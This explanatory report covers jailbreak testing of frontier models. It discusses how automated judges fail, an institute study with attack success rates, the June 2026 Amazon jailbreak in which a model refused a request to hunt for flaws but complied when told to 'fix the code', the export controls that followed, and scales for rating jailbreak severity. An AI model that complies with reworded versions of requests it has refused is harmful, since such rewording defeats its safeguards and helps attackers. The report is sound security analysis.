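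Gao also found that adding harmless-looking text around unchanged harmful text made each of the general models change its verdict in at least 57% of cases. A single refusal at the start of the answer was often enough. In a case like Pliny's, where by Anthropic's account he got the model to continue after it had refused, an automated judge might give too much weight to the refusal and miss what came after it.

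*Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows how much judges can disagree. Two judges graded the same 12 million answers from a small open model, and the success rate was 4.4% with one and 0.3% with the other. Only 0.12% of the answers were flagged by both. The more lenient judge had passed 60% of the answers that the stricter judge flagged, so the stricter judge was not simply choosing the worst cases from the other's list.

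Comparisons with human graders show that automated judges both miss harmful answers and flag harmless ones. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that Llama Guard, a widely used classifier, marked many harmless answers as unsafe. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts graded a sample of 270 answers, of which the judge missed 26 harmful ones and wrongly flagged about ten. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) raises the possibility that some new attacks in published results appear stronger than old ones only because they are better at fooling the judge. Using several judges helps to reveal such problems. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate agreement between judges and reports its results under more than one.

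### The AI4I study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) used several judges in a much larger test of the two models at the centre of the June dispute. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, started with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to child safety. An AI attacker used four families of technique to try to get the models to comply. Three judge models from different developers then regraded every apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least two rated the answer harmful.

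| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Search through many rewritten prompts, keeping the promising ones | 11.51% | 6.10% |
| Repeated rewriting after each refusal (incomplete for both models) | 7.98% | 4.30% |
| Persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.67% | 0.54% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes | 0.18% | 0.04% |

The judges confirmed 1,620 harmful answers from Opus and 702 from Fable. Franco concludes that even the best models are "reliably breakable" under sustained automated pressure. "Reliably" is a strong word for an attack that failed on about 94% of requests to Fable, though an attacker with many possible requests would still find some that work. Fable's success rate also depends on the denominator, and falls to about 1.1% if all four types of attack are pooled, because the fixed disguises account for most of the attempts.

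Only five of Fable's 702 harmful answers concerned cybersecurity, compared with 269 of Opus's 1,620. The study therefore gives little evidence that Fable's cyber safeguards were easy to bypass, but it does show that automated attacks could get harmful answers from Fable on other subjects, particularly child safety and abusive or discriminatory speech.

Franco reached both models through another company's gateway, so here too some answers may have come from a different model than the one requested. If the gateway had sent many of Fable's blocked cyber requests to Opus and recorded the answers as Fable's, Fable's cyber figure would probably have been much higher. But a routing fault did halt one of the Fable tests partway through. The study also did not model all the safeguards of a live product, and Franco expects those safeguards would reduce real-world success.

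The panel of judges made false alarms less likely, but it could not catch harmful answers that the first automated grader had missed, because it received only the answers that grader had marked as successes. Franco acknowledges that the panel may also have accepted some fluent but useless answers. Agreement among three language models doesn't show that instructions would work, so an expert would still need to check the most serious answers.

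### Other requests, and a test after the fix

Trying the technique on other requests keeps people from mistaking a narrow jailbreak for a universal one, and can show that a finding is more serious than its first example suggests. The tester should choose the requests in advance, include some that the developer clearly prohibits, and use the same technique throughout. Franco's strongest attack used newly written prompts for each request, so its hundreds of successes do not amount to one reusable jailbreak. Pliny's screenshots covered several subjects, but that alone doesn't show how often one technique would work within any of them. SecurityWeek reported that before Fable 5's launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on it in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. That made a universal jailbreak less likely but could not rule one out.

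Once the developer has made a fix, the tester should repeat the original prompts and then try variations. The original prompts may fail only because a classifier has learned to recognise their wording, while the underlying weakness remains. The tester should also try harmless requests, since a developer can stop almost any jailbreak by blocking too much. Majumdar and colleagues likewise recommend checking that a fix has not introduced new problems.

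Older techniques are also worth retesting. 0DIN, a company that runs a bug bounty for AI systems, says that eleven jailbreaks it already knew of worked on Fable 5. It describes its job as testing every model against everything that has worked before. 0DIN has a commercial interest in such testing, and its count alone doesn't show how harmful the answers were. Retesting is still sensible, because an attacker can try a known technique with little effort.

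### What a report should contain

A checkable report needs a lot of detail, some of which could help an attacker. The finder can publish evidence about how the test worked and send the dangerous material only to the developer.

| Public report | Private report to the developer |
|---|---|
| Model, platform, date and settings | Response identifiers and complete logs, including any switch between models |
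| Number of attempts, successes and refusals | Exact prompts, including those that failed |
| Kinds of request tried, and what counted as success | The requests themselves and the full answers |
| Who graded the answers, and how often they agreed | The expert's notes on which parts are correct and usable |
| Whether anyone else reproduced the result | Everything needed to reproduce it |

Franco presents examples safely by printing a few requests with the opening words of the model's reply, cutting the reply before anything useful, and marking the cut. Readers can see that the model agreed to help, but they have to trust the judges about the rest. A government institute such as UK AISI could examine the full answers and publish only its verdict. To show that a technique preserves a model's skill, the finder can test the model on harmless questions with known answers, as Nikolić and colleagues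 did, and publish those results in full.

Developers can also publish more when they reject a claim. Anthropic could have listed Pliny's screenshots by number and stated which model produced each answer and whether a classifier had triggered, without repeating the content. Pliny could then have responded with his own logs.

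## How was the June 2026 jailbreak report on Claude Fable 5 handled?

The same week Pliny posted his screenshots, researchers at Amazon found a different way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their finding led the US government to restrict a commercial AI model for the first time, and Anthropic withdrew the model from every customer for more than two weeks. Amazon doesn't appear to have published the researchers' report. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic, one expert Anthropic consulted, and officials who spoke to journalists.

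### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

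*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the next few days. While testing Fable 5, Amazon's researchers got it to give information that could help with a cyberattack, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call he had scheduled about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

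Politico's reporting in June suggests that the government may have started the conversation. Its unnamed source said officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Amazon's public statement is consistent with either version, saying only that governments often "seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that it keeps such discussions private. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from what followed. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

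There are conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source on Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

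Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it needs an extra export licence. US rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

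Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### What the researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws, read the report at Anthropic's request and describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and a Claude Opus model to examine the code for security problems. Fable refused, but it complied when they asked it to fix the code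 instead. The researchers then turned the output into scripts for testing the fixes, which took several manual steps.

Anthropic confirmed on 30 June that Fable had identified a number of vulnerabilities, and added that the model had written code showing how to exploit one of them. Moussouris doesn't mention an exploit, but she and Anthropic may be describing the same output, since one way to test a repair is to attack the flaw and see whether the attack still works.

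Moussouris did not consider any of this a bypass, because finding, fixing and testing are what defenders most need from a model. She is right about the value of the work, but Fable complied with a reworded version of a request it had just refused, so a safeguard did fail in the broad sense. An attacker could also benefit, since the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, as Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’*.

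Anthropic called the behaviour a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. Its July list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block partly supports this, since repairing known flaws and finding easy ones fall into the list's two mildest categories. But the list puts exploit development in the high-risk category, with no exception for exploits that other models can write. By that standard, Fable 5 should not have written the demonstration, even if it helped an attacker very little.

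Moussouris is a useful but not neutral witness. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), but Anthropic chose her, and she had earlier spent years negotiating export-control exemptions for defensive security work. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat", but that has no bearing on whether she described the jailbreak report correctly.

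### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic told officials on 12 June that other models could achieve the same results, then spent part of the next two weeks testing this. It found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tried also reproduced the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. If the comparison is sound, the outputs in the report gave an attacker no new capability.

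Anthropic is an interested party, since its most powerful public model was offline and it had filed to sell shares to the public. Its account omits the number of vulnerabilities, the prompts, the number of attempts and how much help each model received. Those details matter because a model's task is much easier if someone points it to the faulty lines. Amazon and the government could check the comparison, since both reviewed the evidence with Anthropic.

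Other experts agree with Anthropic, but they offer judgements rather than a second test. Moussouris wrote in July that other leading models would find the same bugs. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter arguing that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. By Moussouris's account, her fellow signatories had not read the Amazon report. Their general claim also conflicts with Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

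The comparison also doesn't show what the technique could have gotten Fable to find in harder code. The researchers used known flaws, which a model may have read about in training, and flaws they had planted themselves, and weaker models could find these. A better test would check whether the same rewording got Fable to find difficult, unpublished flaws that only Mythos had been able to find. Anthropic says the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it doesn't report a test of this kind in its account.

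### The case for acting quickly

Officials described a much more serious jailbreak. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest public account. He said a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly".

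Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* goes further, reporting that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities. The public descriptions of the Amazon report don't support this. Mythos is notable for finding several flaws and linking them into a complete attack without human help, and Kahn concludes that the technique Moussouris described did not unlock that ability. The other companies may have found something worse, but neither Sacks nor Fox Business gives technical details.

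Uncertainty about the jailbreak gave the government a better argument. By Friday officials had heard from several companies, and Mythos, the model underneath Fable, was extremely capable. It had been the first model to complete both of the simulated environments in which UK AISI tests hacking ability. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) notes that UK AISI's testers developed a jailbreak of Fable for single exchanges within hours. After two more days they could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps, according to a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but it could not have known by Friday afternoon how far Amazon's technique might extend.

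This uncertainty was a good reason to investigate urgently, and perhaps to pause access to Fable while testers tried the technique on harder code. It is a much weaker reason to restrict access indefinitely. The officials who imposed the controls have not published a technical assessment. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), S&P Global (2026) reports.

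CAISI doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the jailbreak. Anthropic is the only source for CAISI's praise of Fable's safeguards, both old and new. If CAISI did think highly of the old safeguards, that weakens the case for the controls, though it may have formed that opinion only after Lutnick sent his letter.

The argument that time was short is also mixed. Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so a dangerous technique could have spread quickly. But if weaker models could do everything in the report, taking Fable offline did little to stop anyone from doing it. Anthropic also could have met the 90-minute deadline only by withdrawing the models, since there was no time for a repair. It announced its new classifier 18 days later.

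Anthropic's conduct on the day may have made the outcome worse. Senior White House officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort after they had spent hours asking the company to work with them. In Politico's account, relayed by Nolan, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, and Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to fix anything. Even if Amodei was right about the jailbreak, offering to pause access for a day or two of joint testing would probably have harmed the company less than the suspension did.

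### Was the jailbreak the only reason?

The export controls were an odd response to a jailbreak. As written, they would still have let an American attacker use the technique on Fable. They also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to selected organisations.

Officials had worried for weeks about who could use Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. A source close to Anthropic says the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked.

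*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the White House did not raise this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Nolan, summarizing the article, says the group used Amazon's jailbreak, but the article doesn't include that claim.

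When Lutnick lifted the controls, he referred to his department's evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a product will reach people who should not have it. This wording fits a concern about access at least as well as a concern about a particular jailbreak. If access was a large part of the concern, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models could have addressed only some of it.

### The case against the controls

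Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. This is a serious objection, since testers keep finding jailbreaks in every developer's models. The administration's answer, as one official told Axios, was that other models were not national security threats because they had not passed the level of capability that Mythos had reached. On that reasoning, though, the jailbreak matters only if it released Mythos-level abilities, and nobody has publicly shown that it did.

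Critics also object that the government acted without a shared way to judge severity. Anthropic acknowledged that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to treat as urgent, and that governments had none for when to act. It began drafting a severity scale with Amazon and other companies only after the government imposed the controls. The lack of a scale also weakens Anthropic's position, because "narrow" and "minor" were its own labels. CNAS recommends that the government set up a standing process to reproduce a reported jailbreak, try variations, test it on other developers' models and grade it before deciding how to respond.

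Officials could have compared Fable with other models even without an agreed scale. They needed only the report, the code and access to the other models, and a first check would probably have taken hours rather than weeks. Anthropic told them on Friday that the other models could do the same things. There is no public evidence that the government compared the models before Lutnick sent his letter. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision, and said that no such review was required.

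The letter's legal basis was also uncertain. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". He thought Lutnick had relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially where users only send requests and receive answers. Senator Mark Warner accepted that some models might warrant export restrictions, but wanted a transparent process with consistent standards, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

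The suspension also harmed security, because organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their software lost it for at least two weeks, while attackers could keep using other models. On the public evidence, the government had good reason to demand urgent testing, but not to keep both models offline for as long as it did. Evidence that officials have not released could change that judgement, particularly if it concerns who had obtained access to Mythos.

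### What the 99% fix covers

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The company says the answers that still get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies to one technique. The classifier may also catch some variations, but the figure doesn't measure how many, or how Fable would respond to an unrelated jailbreak. Anthropic hasn't said how many attempts it tested or how much they differed. Someone who kept trying might eventually get an answer, though whether it was useful would depend on whether Anthropic is right about the remaining answers.

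The fix also achieves less because blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, so the user might get much the same result. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus could find every vulnerability that Fable found in the report and produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had also said that other public models could find these flaws without any bypass. The new classifier is useful mainly if the technique could have led Fable to harder flaws that Opus would miss, and Anthropic has not published evidence about that.

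It is also unclear how much the classifier contributed to the government's decision to lift the controls. Reuters saw Lutnick's letter of 30 June, and DW reports that he acted after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

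The 99% figure does not measure how often the classifier blocks legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledged that such false alarms increased but gave no rate, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique, but the fix also hindered defenders, much as she had warned. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. When the classifier flags their requests, they get a weaker model instead. Anthropic said it would refine its classifiers over the following weeks to reduce these false alarms, and opened a programme for researchers to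 report further jailbreaks.

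## How is the severity of a jailbreak scored?

In June 2026, Anthropic called the Amazon jailbreak minor while US officials treated it as a threat to national security, and neither side had a published scale for rating its severity. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have since each drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks. 0DIN already had its own, which it uses to sort reports to its bug bounty. All three scales borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way to rate flaws in ordinary software.

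### CVSS, the scale for software flaws

CVSS gives each flaw a number from 0 to 10. To calculate the basic score, an assessor answers a fixed set of questions. Some concern how hard the flaw is to exploit, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet or needs an account first. Others concern whether an attack would expose or alter the affected system's data or stop the system working. A published formula turns the answers into a score, and 9 or above counts as critical. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* credits CVSS with giving software makers, security teams and regulators a common reference point for nearly two decades.

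This scheme fits jailbreaks badly because its damage questions are about the system that contains the flaw. If someone jailbreaks a chatbot into writing ransomware, the developer's own data stays private and its service keeps running. The attacker may harm someone else weeks later, using other tools. Under CVSS, a flaw that causes none of the three kinds of damage scores 0, however easy it is to exploit, so a strict assessor could give 0 to a jailbreak that helps someone shut down a hospital.

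A software flaw also tends to have one fairly stable effect, whereas the effect of a jailbreak depends on what the attacker asks for. CVSS doesn't account for the attacker's alternatives. A flaw that exposes patient records is just as serious even if the attacker could have guessed a password instead. Alternatives matter a great deal for a jailbreak, since a model's advice on ransomware adds little if a free tool already does the same job.

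People have relied too heavily on CVSS even for software. Resilient Cyber notes that the score omits whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, whether the affected machine is exposed and how much the business depends on it. It cites research which found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision method that considers more of the circumstances. Security teams now supplement CVSS with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. With its third version, an organisation could cover the same risk with one-eighth of the repair work. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would need records of real misuse, most of which developers hold.

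### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026 and is working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic hopes a shared standard will help developers decide which findings to deal with first and give governments consistent descriptions of the risk. The levels run from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

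An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What the assessor judges | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one successful use takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Results that existing tools already give | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single software flaw | Many different targets or tasks |
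| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | A technique that is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different kinds of skill. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help an experienced hacker or only a beginner, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. A jailbreak could require great skill in prompting and still produce nothing a competent hacker needs.

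Output quality also affects capability gain. If a technique produces twenty supposed flaws and only an expert could tell which three are real, the score falls, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

If capability gain is 0, the assessor stops scoring and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. The assessor may raise that level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the model has produced something severe enough to require a response by itself, no fix will be available soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another that is still open.

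Stopping at zero makes more sense in a scale that otherwise adds scores if each extra point multiplies the risk, as the steep levels suggest. Adding points then amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them, which are roughly the help an attacker gets per attack, the number of possible targets and the number of people able to use the technique. If the attacker gets no help, the product is zero. A zero on one of the other axes doesn't have the same effect, because it stands for a small quantity rather than none. For example, a technique that works on only one flaw scores 0 for breadth but still works on that flaw.

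### The Log4Shell examples

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in Log4j, a free logging library that a vast number of Java programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers take over servers remotely.

Two of Anthropic's examples imagine a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell in December 2021. Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could have found it then, so the capability gain is large. Even if the technique found nothing else and scored 0 for breadth, the assessor could raise the severity level, because one of Anthropic's reasons for raising it is a previously unknown critical flaw in widely deployed software.

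In the remaining example, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find the same flaw. The model does essentially the same thing as in the other two examples, but by now Log4Shell is famous and every scanner detects it. The capability gain is 0, so the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

Log4Shell itself still has a CVSS score of 10, the maximum, because a server that runs the old software is as easy to take over as it ever was. CVSS measures how dangerous the flaw is, whereas CJS measures how much the jailbreak adds to that danger. The rule against lowering a level doesn't prevent the fall to 0, because it applies only within a single assessment. Someone who scores the jailbreak again years later starts afresh and compares the result with newer tools. A CJS level therefore means little without its date and a list of the tools used in the comparison.

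The examples also show a weakness in the rule about zero gain. A researcher who wants to demonstrate a jailbreak safely has good reason to choose an old flaw such as Log4Shell. If the assessor scores only that demonstration, the gain is 0 and the process ends before anyone examines breadth, even though the same technique might also uncover unknown flaws. Assessors should try the technique on harder requests and score the most dangerous result. Anthropic's general definition supports this because it refers to the capabilities that a jailbreak "unblocks", but each Log4Shell example gives the score for a single discovery.

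The difference could have affected the Amazon jailbreak's score in June. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would put it at CJS-0. An assessor who first tried the technique on harder flaws might have scored it the same or much higher.

### The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Like Anthropic's draft, it covers only cybersecurity and has four components: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The assessor scores each from 0 to 3. Capability gain again depends on what other tools can do at the time, so a rating can go out of date.

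The two frameworks differ mainly in how much the overall rating depends on capability gain. In Anthropic's draft, capability gain overrides the other axes only when its score is 0. In the Forum's framework, according to Tom's Hardware, it sets both a minimum and a maximum for the overall rating. This keeps a jailbreak that yields little from getting the highest rating, even if it is broad and easy to use, and prevents an obscure one that yields a great deal from getting the lowest.

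Under Anthropic's draft, two jailbreaks that are equally easy to turn into an attack can get the same total score even if one helps an attacker much more. For example, one jailbreak might greatly help an attacker with a single flaw and be very hard to find, scoring 3 for capability gain and 0 for both breadth and discoverability. Another might help slightly with a few tasks and be somewhat easier to find, scoring 1 on each of those three axes. Both would start at the same severity level unless an assessor decided to raise one. A floor and a ceiling based on capability gain would raise the first rating and limit the second without relying on an assessor's discretion. That seems a better way to treat a technique that could give an attacker something new.

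The scope component may need revision. Kumari describes it as how broad or powerful the unlocked capability is, but breadth and power are different, and capability gain already includes power. An assessor who followed that description could count power twice.

The Forum calls version 1.0 an initial release and plans to test it on a range of jailbreaks. It is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. The scoring could change after that, so anyone who quotes a rating should also give the version.

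### 0DIN's JEF score

0DIN has a different problem from the big developers. Outsiders send it many jailbreaks for many companies' models, and it has to rank them. In 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*, the company introduced its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF) with the argument that jailbreaks need a common language of the kind that CVSS gave to software flaws. The score runs from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*S* + 0.3*F*)

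*V* is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique works on, *M* is the share of tested models it works on, and *S* is the share of tested subjects it works for. *F* is the average output quality, as a fraction of a perfect mark. If nobody can adapt the technique to other subjects, *S* is 0. Vendors carry more weight than models, presumably because two models from one company are likely to share training and safeguards.

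0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, the current description of the score, gives the example of a technique that succeeds on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an output quality of 80%. The technique gets 1.5 points for vendors, 1.05 for models, 2 for subjects and 2.4 for quality, for a total score of 6.95.

The formula is the same as in the original post, but 0DIN has raised the cap on the number of models from 10 to 31. If the technique in the example still worked on only seven models and 0DIN divided seven by 31 instead of 10, the score would drop from 6.95 to 6.24.

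The subjects tested have also changed. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) described seven scoring modules covering illegal drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright. It also described a way for outside contributors to add more modules. The current description lists five standard tests: two on illegal drugs and one each on a nerve agent, anthrax and copyrighted text. JEF scores are safely comparable only if they come from the same models and tests.

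The tests run automatically and check for content that a good answer would contain. An answer must score at least 70% to qualify for 0DIN's bounty, or 80% in the copyright test, which measures how closely the model's text matches a passage from a published novel. This method makes the scores easy to repeat, but it also means that a high quality score shows how much already known material the model reproduced, such as a passage that anyone could read in a library.

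0DIN also requires a technique to work on at least one model outside the Grok, Mistral and Cohere Command R families, which it considers too willing to break content rules.

### A jailbreak that scores 9.7 and 0

Suppose a jailbreak works on every vendor, every model and every subject, cybersecurity included. Its answers average 90% for quality, but all of them contain only what textbooks, public websites and ordinary security tools already provide. The JEF score is

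10 × (0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 9.7

The jailbreak is rated CJS-0, or informational, on Anthropic's scale because its capability gain is 0, even though it is nearly the worst possible jailbreak by the other measure.

The order can also reverse. A trick might work on only one model from one vendor and be impossible to adapt to anything else, but get that model to find an unknown critical flaw in software that millions of companies use. If graders gave the output full marks, and 0DIN tested five vendors and 31 models, the JEF score would be 10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.032 + 0 + 0.3 × 1), or about 3.5. Anthropic's assessor would give the trick a high score for capability gain and would have good reason to raise the final level.

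| Hypothetical jailbreak | JEF score | Anthropic's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Works everywhere, yields only public knowledge | 9.7 | CJS-0 |
| Works on one model, finds one unknown critical flaw | About 3.5 | High capability gain, and grounds to raise the level |

Both scales are valid here, but they measure different things. JEF rates a technique by how much of the industry's safeguards it defeats. A score of 9.7 gives every developer good reason to start on a repair, because the same technique may extract something much worse from next year's models. CJS rates what an attacker gains now, which is closer to what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to wake its engineers at night, or a government when deciding whether to restrict a product. The Forum's framework has the same purpose as Anthropic's, but is also meant to lead different companies to similar ratings.

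The scales treat similar evidence in opposite ways. A technique's JEF score goes up if the technique also works on other companies' models, but its CJS level goes down if those models can already supply what the technique unlocks. A headline that reports a jailbreak as "9.7 out of 10" or "level 0" without naming the scale could badly mislead readers.

None of the three helps a business much in working out what a jailbreak would do to its own systems. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that the severity of an incident should depend on its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not on the technique alone. Resilient Cyber makes the same point by comparing a customer service chatbot with a model that can act freely on a company's live infrastructure. The same technique could work equally well on both, but cause embarrassment with the chatbot and a shutdown with the other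 model. The security organisation OWASP is developing a broader scale, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026 and initially focuses on AI agents. For now, a business has to assess most of these consequences itself, and in Resilient Cyber's experience with CVSS, most organisations don't do this kind of assessment.

### When other models improve

A severity score that compares a jailbreak with other available tools can fall while the world becomes more dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that cyber capabilities that are advanced today may become commonplace. If widely available models caught up each year with the previous year's best models, a jailbreak that was critical last year would be CJS-0 this year, even though far more people could now do the same damage.

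A moving baseline makes sense for deciding how to respond to a single jailbreak, because blocking something that every attacker can get elsewhere stops few attacks and takes a useful tool away from defenders. But the resulting scale is not suitable for tracking the overall danger from AI, and a falling average level would not be evidence that models had become safer. Developers could avoid this confusion by publishing, next to each level, a plain description of what a person could do with the jailbroken model.

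The baseline also depends on which attacker the assessor is considering. A scanner that an expert uses daily may be of no use to a beginner. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to state their assumptions about the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and about attackers, from novices to the most capable organised groups. Anthropic's draft gives the most weight to help for experts, so a jailbreak that let thousands of beginners do what experts can already do would get a lower score for capability gain, though it might lead to more attacks. The scores for breadth and ease would partly offset this.

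### When each weak model excuses the next

Suppose three companies' models can all find a certain kind of flaw. All three companies block such requests, but one jailbreak gets past all their safeguards. Each company scores the jailbreak at 0 and doesn't fix it, because an attacker could get the same help from the other two. Yet if all three fixed their models, the attacker could no longer get that help from any of them.

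FAR.AI found wide differences between leading models in its tests, and so concluded in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. It sees the weak models as a reason to raise the standard everywhere, but if severity is scored by capability gain, other developers could treat those models as a reason to relax.

For a company acting alone, the score of 0 is reasonable, because its repair would inconvenience its own users while attackers moved to a competitor. But all the companies can reason this way at once, and then none of them makes the repair. Anthropic's definition compares a jailbreak with "publicly deployed resources", which leaves open whether those include things that another model does only after someone has jailbroken it. The baseline should exclude them and consist of what other models do without a jailbreak, plus whatever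 open-weight models can do, since nobody can recall those models. Anthropic's comparison in June might well pass this stricter test, because the company said that other public models found the same flaws without any bypass.

When a technique works on several companies' models, the companies could also score it together, as if a fix would reach all their models at the same time. The Forum is an obvious place to do this, though the technique could still work on the models of a company outside it.

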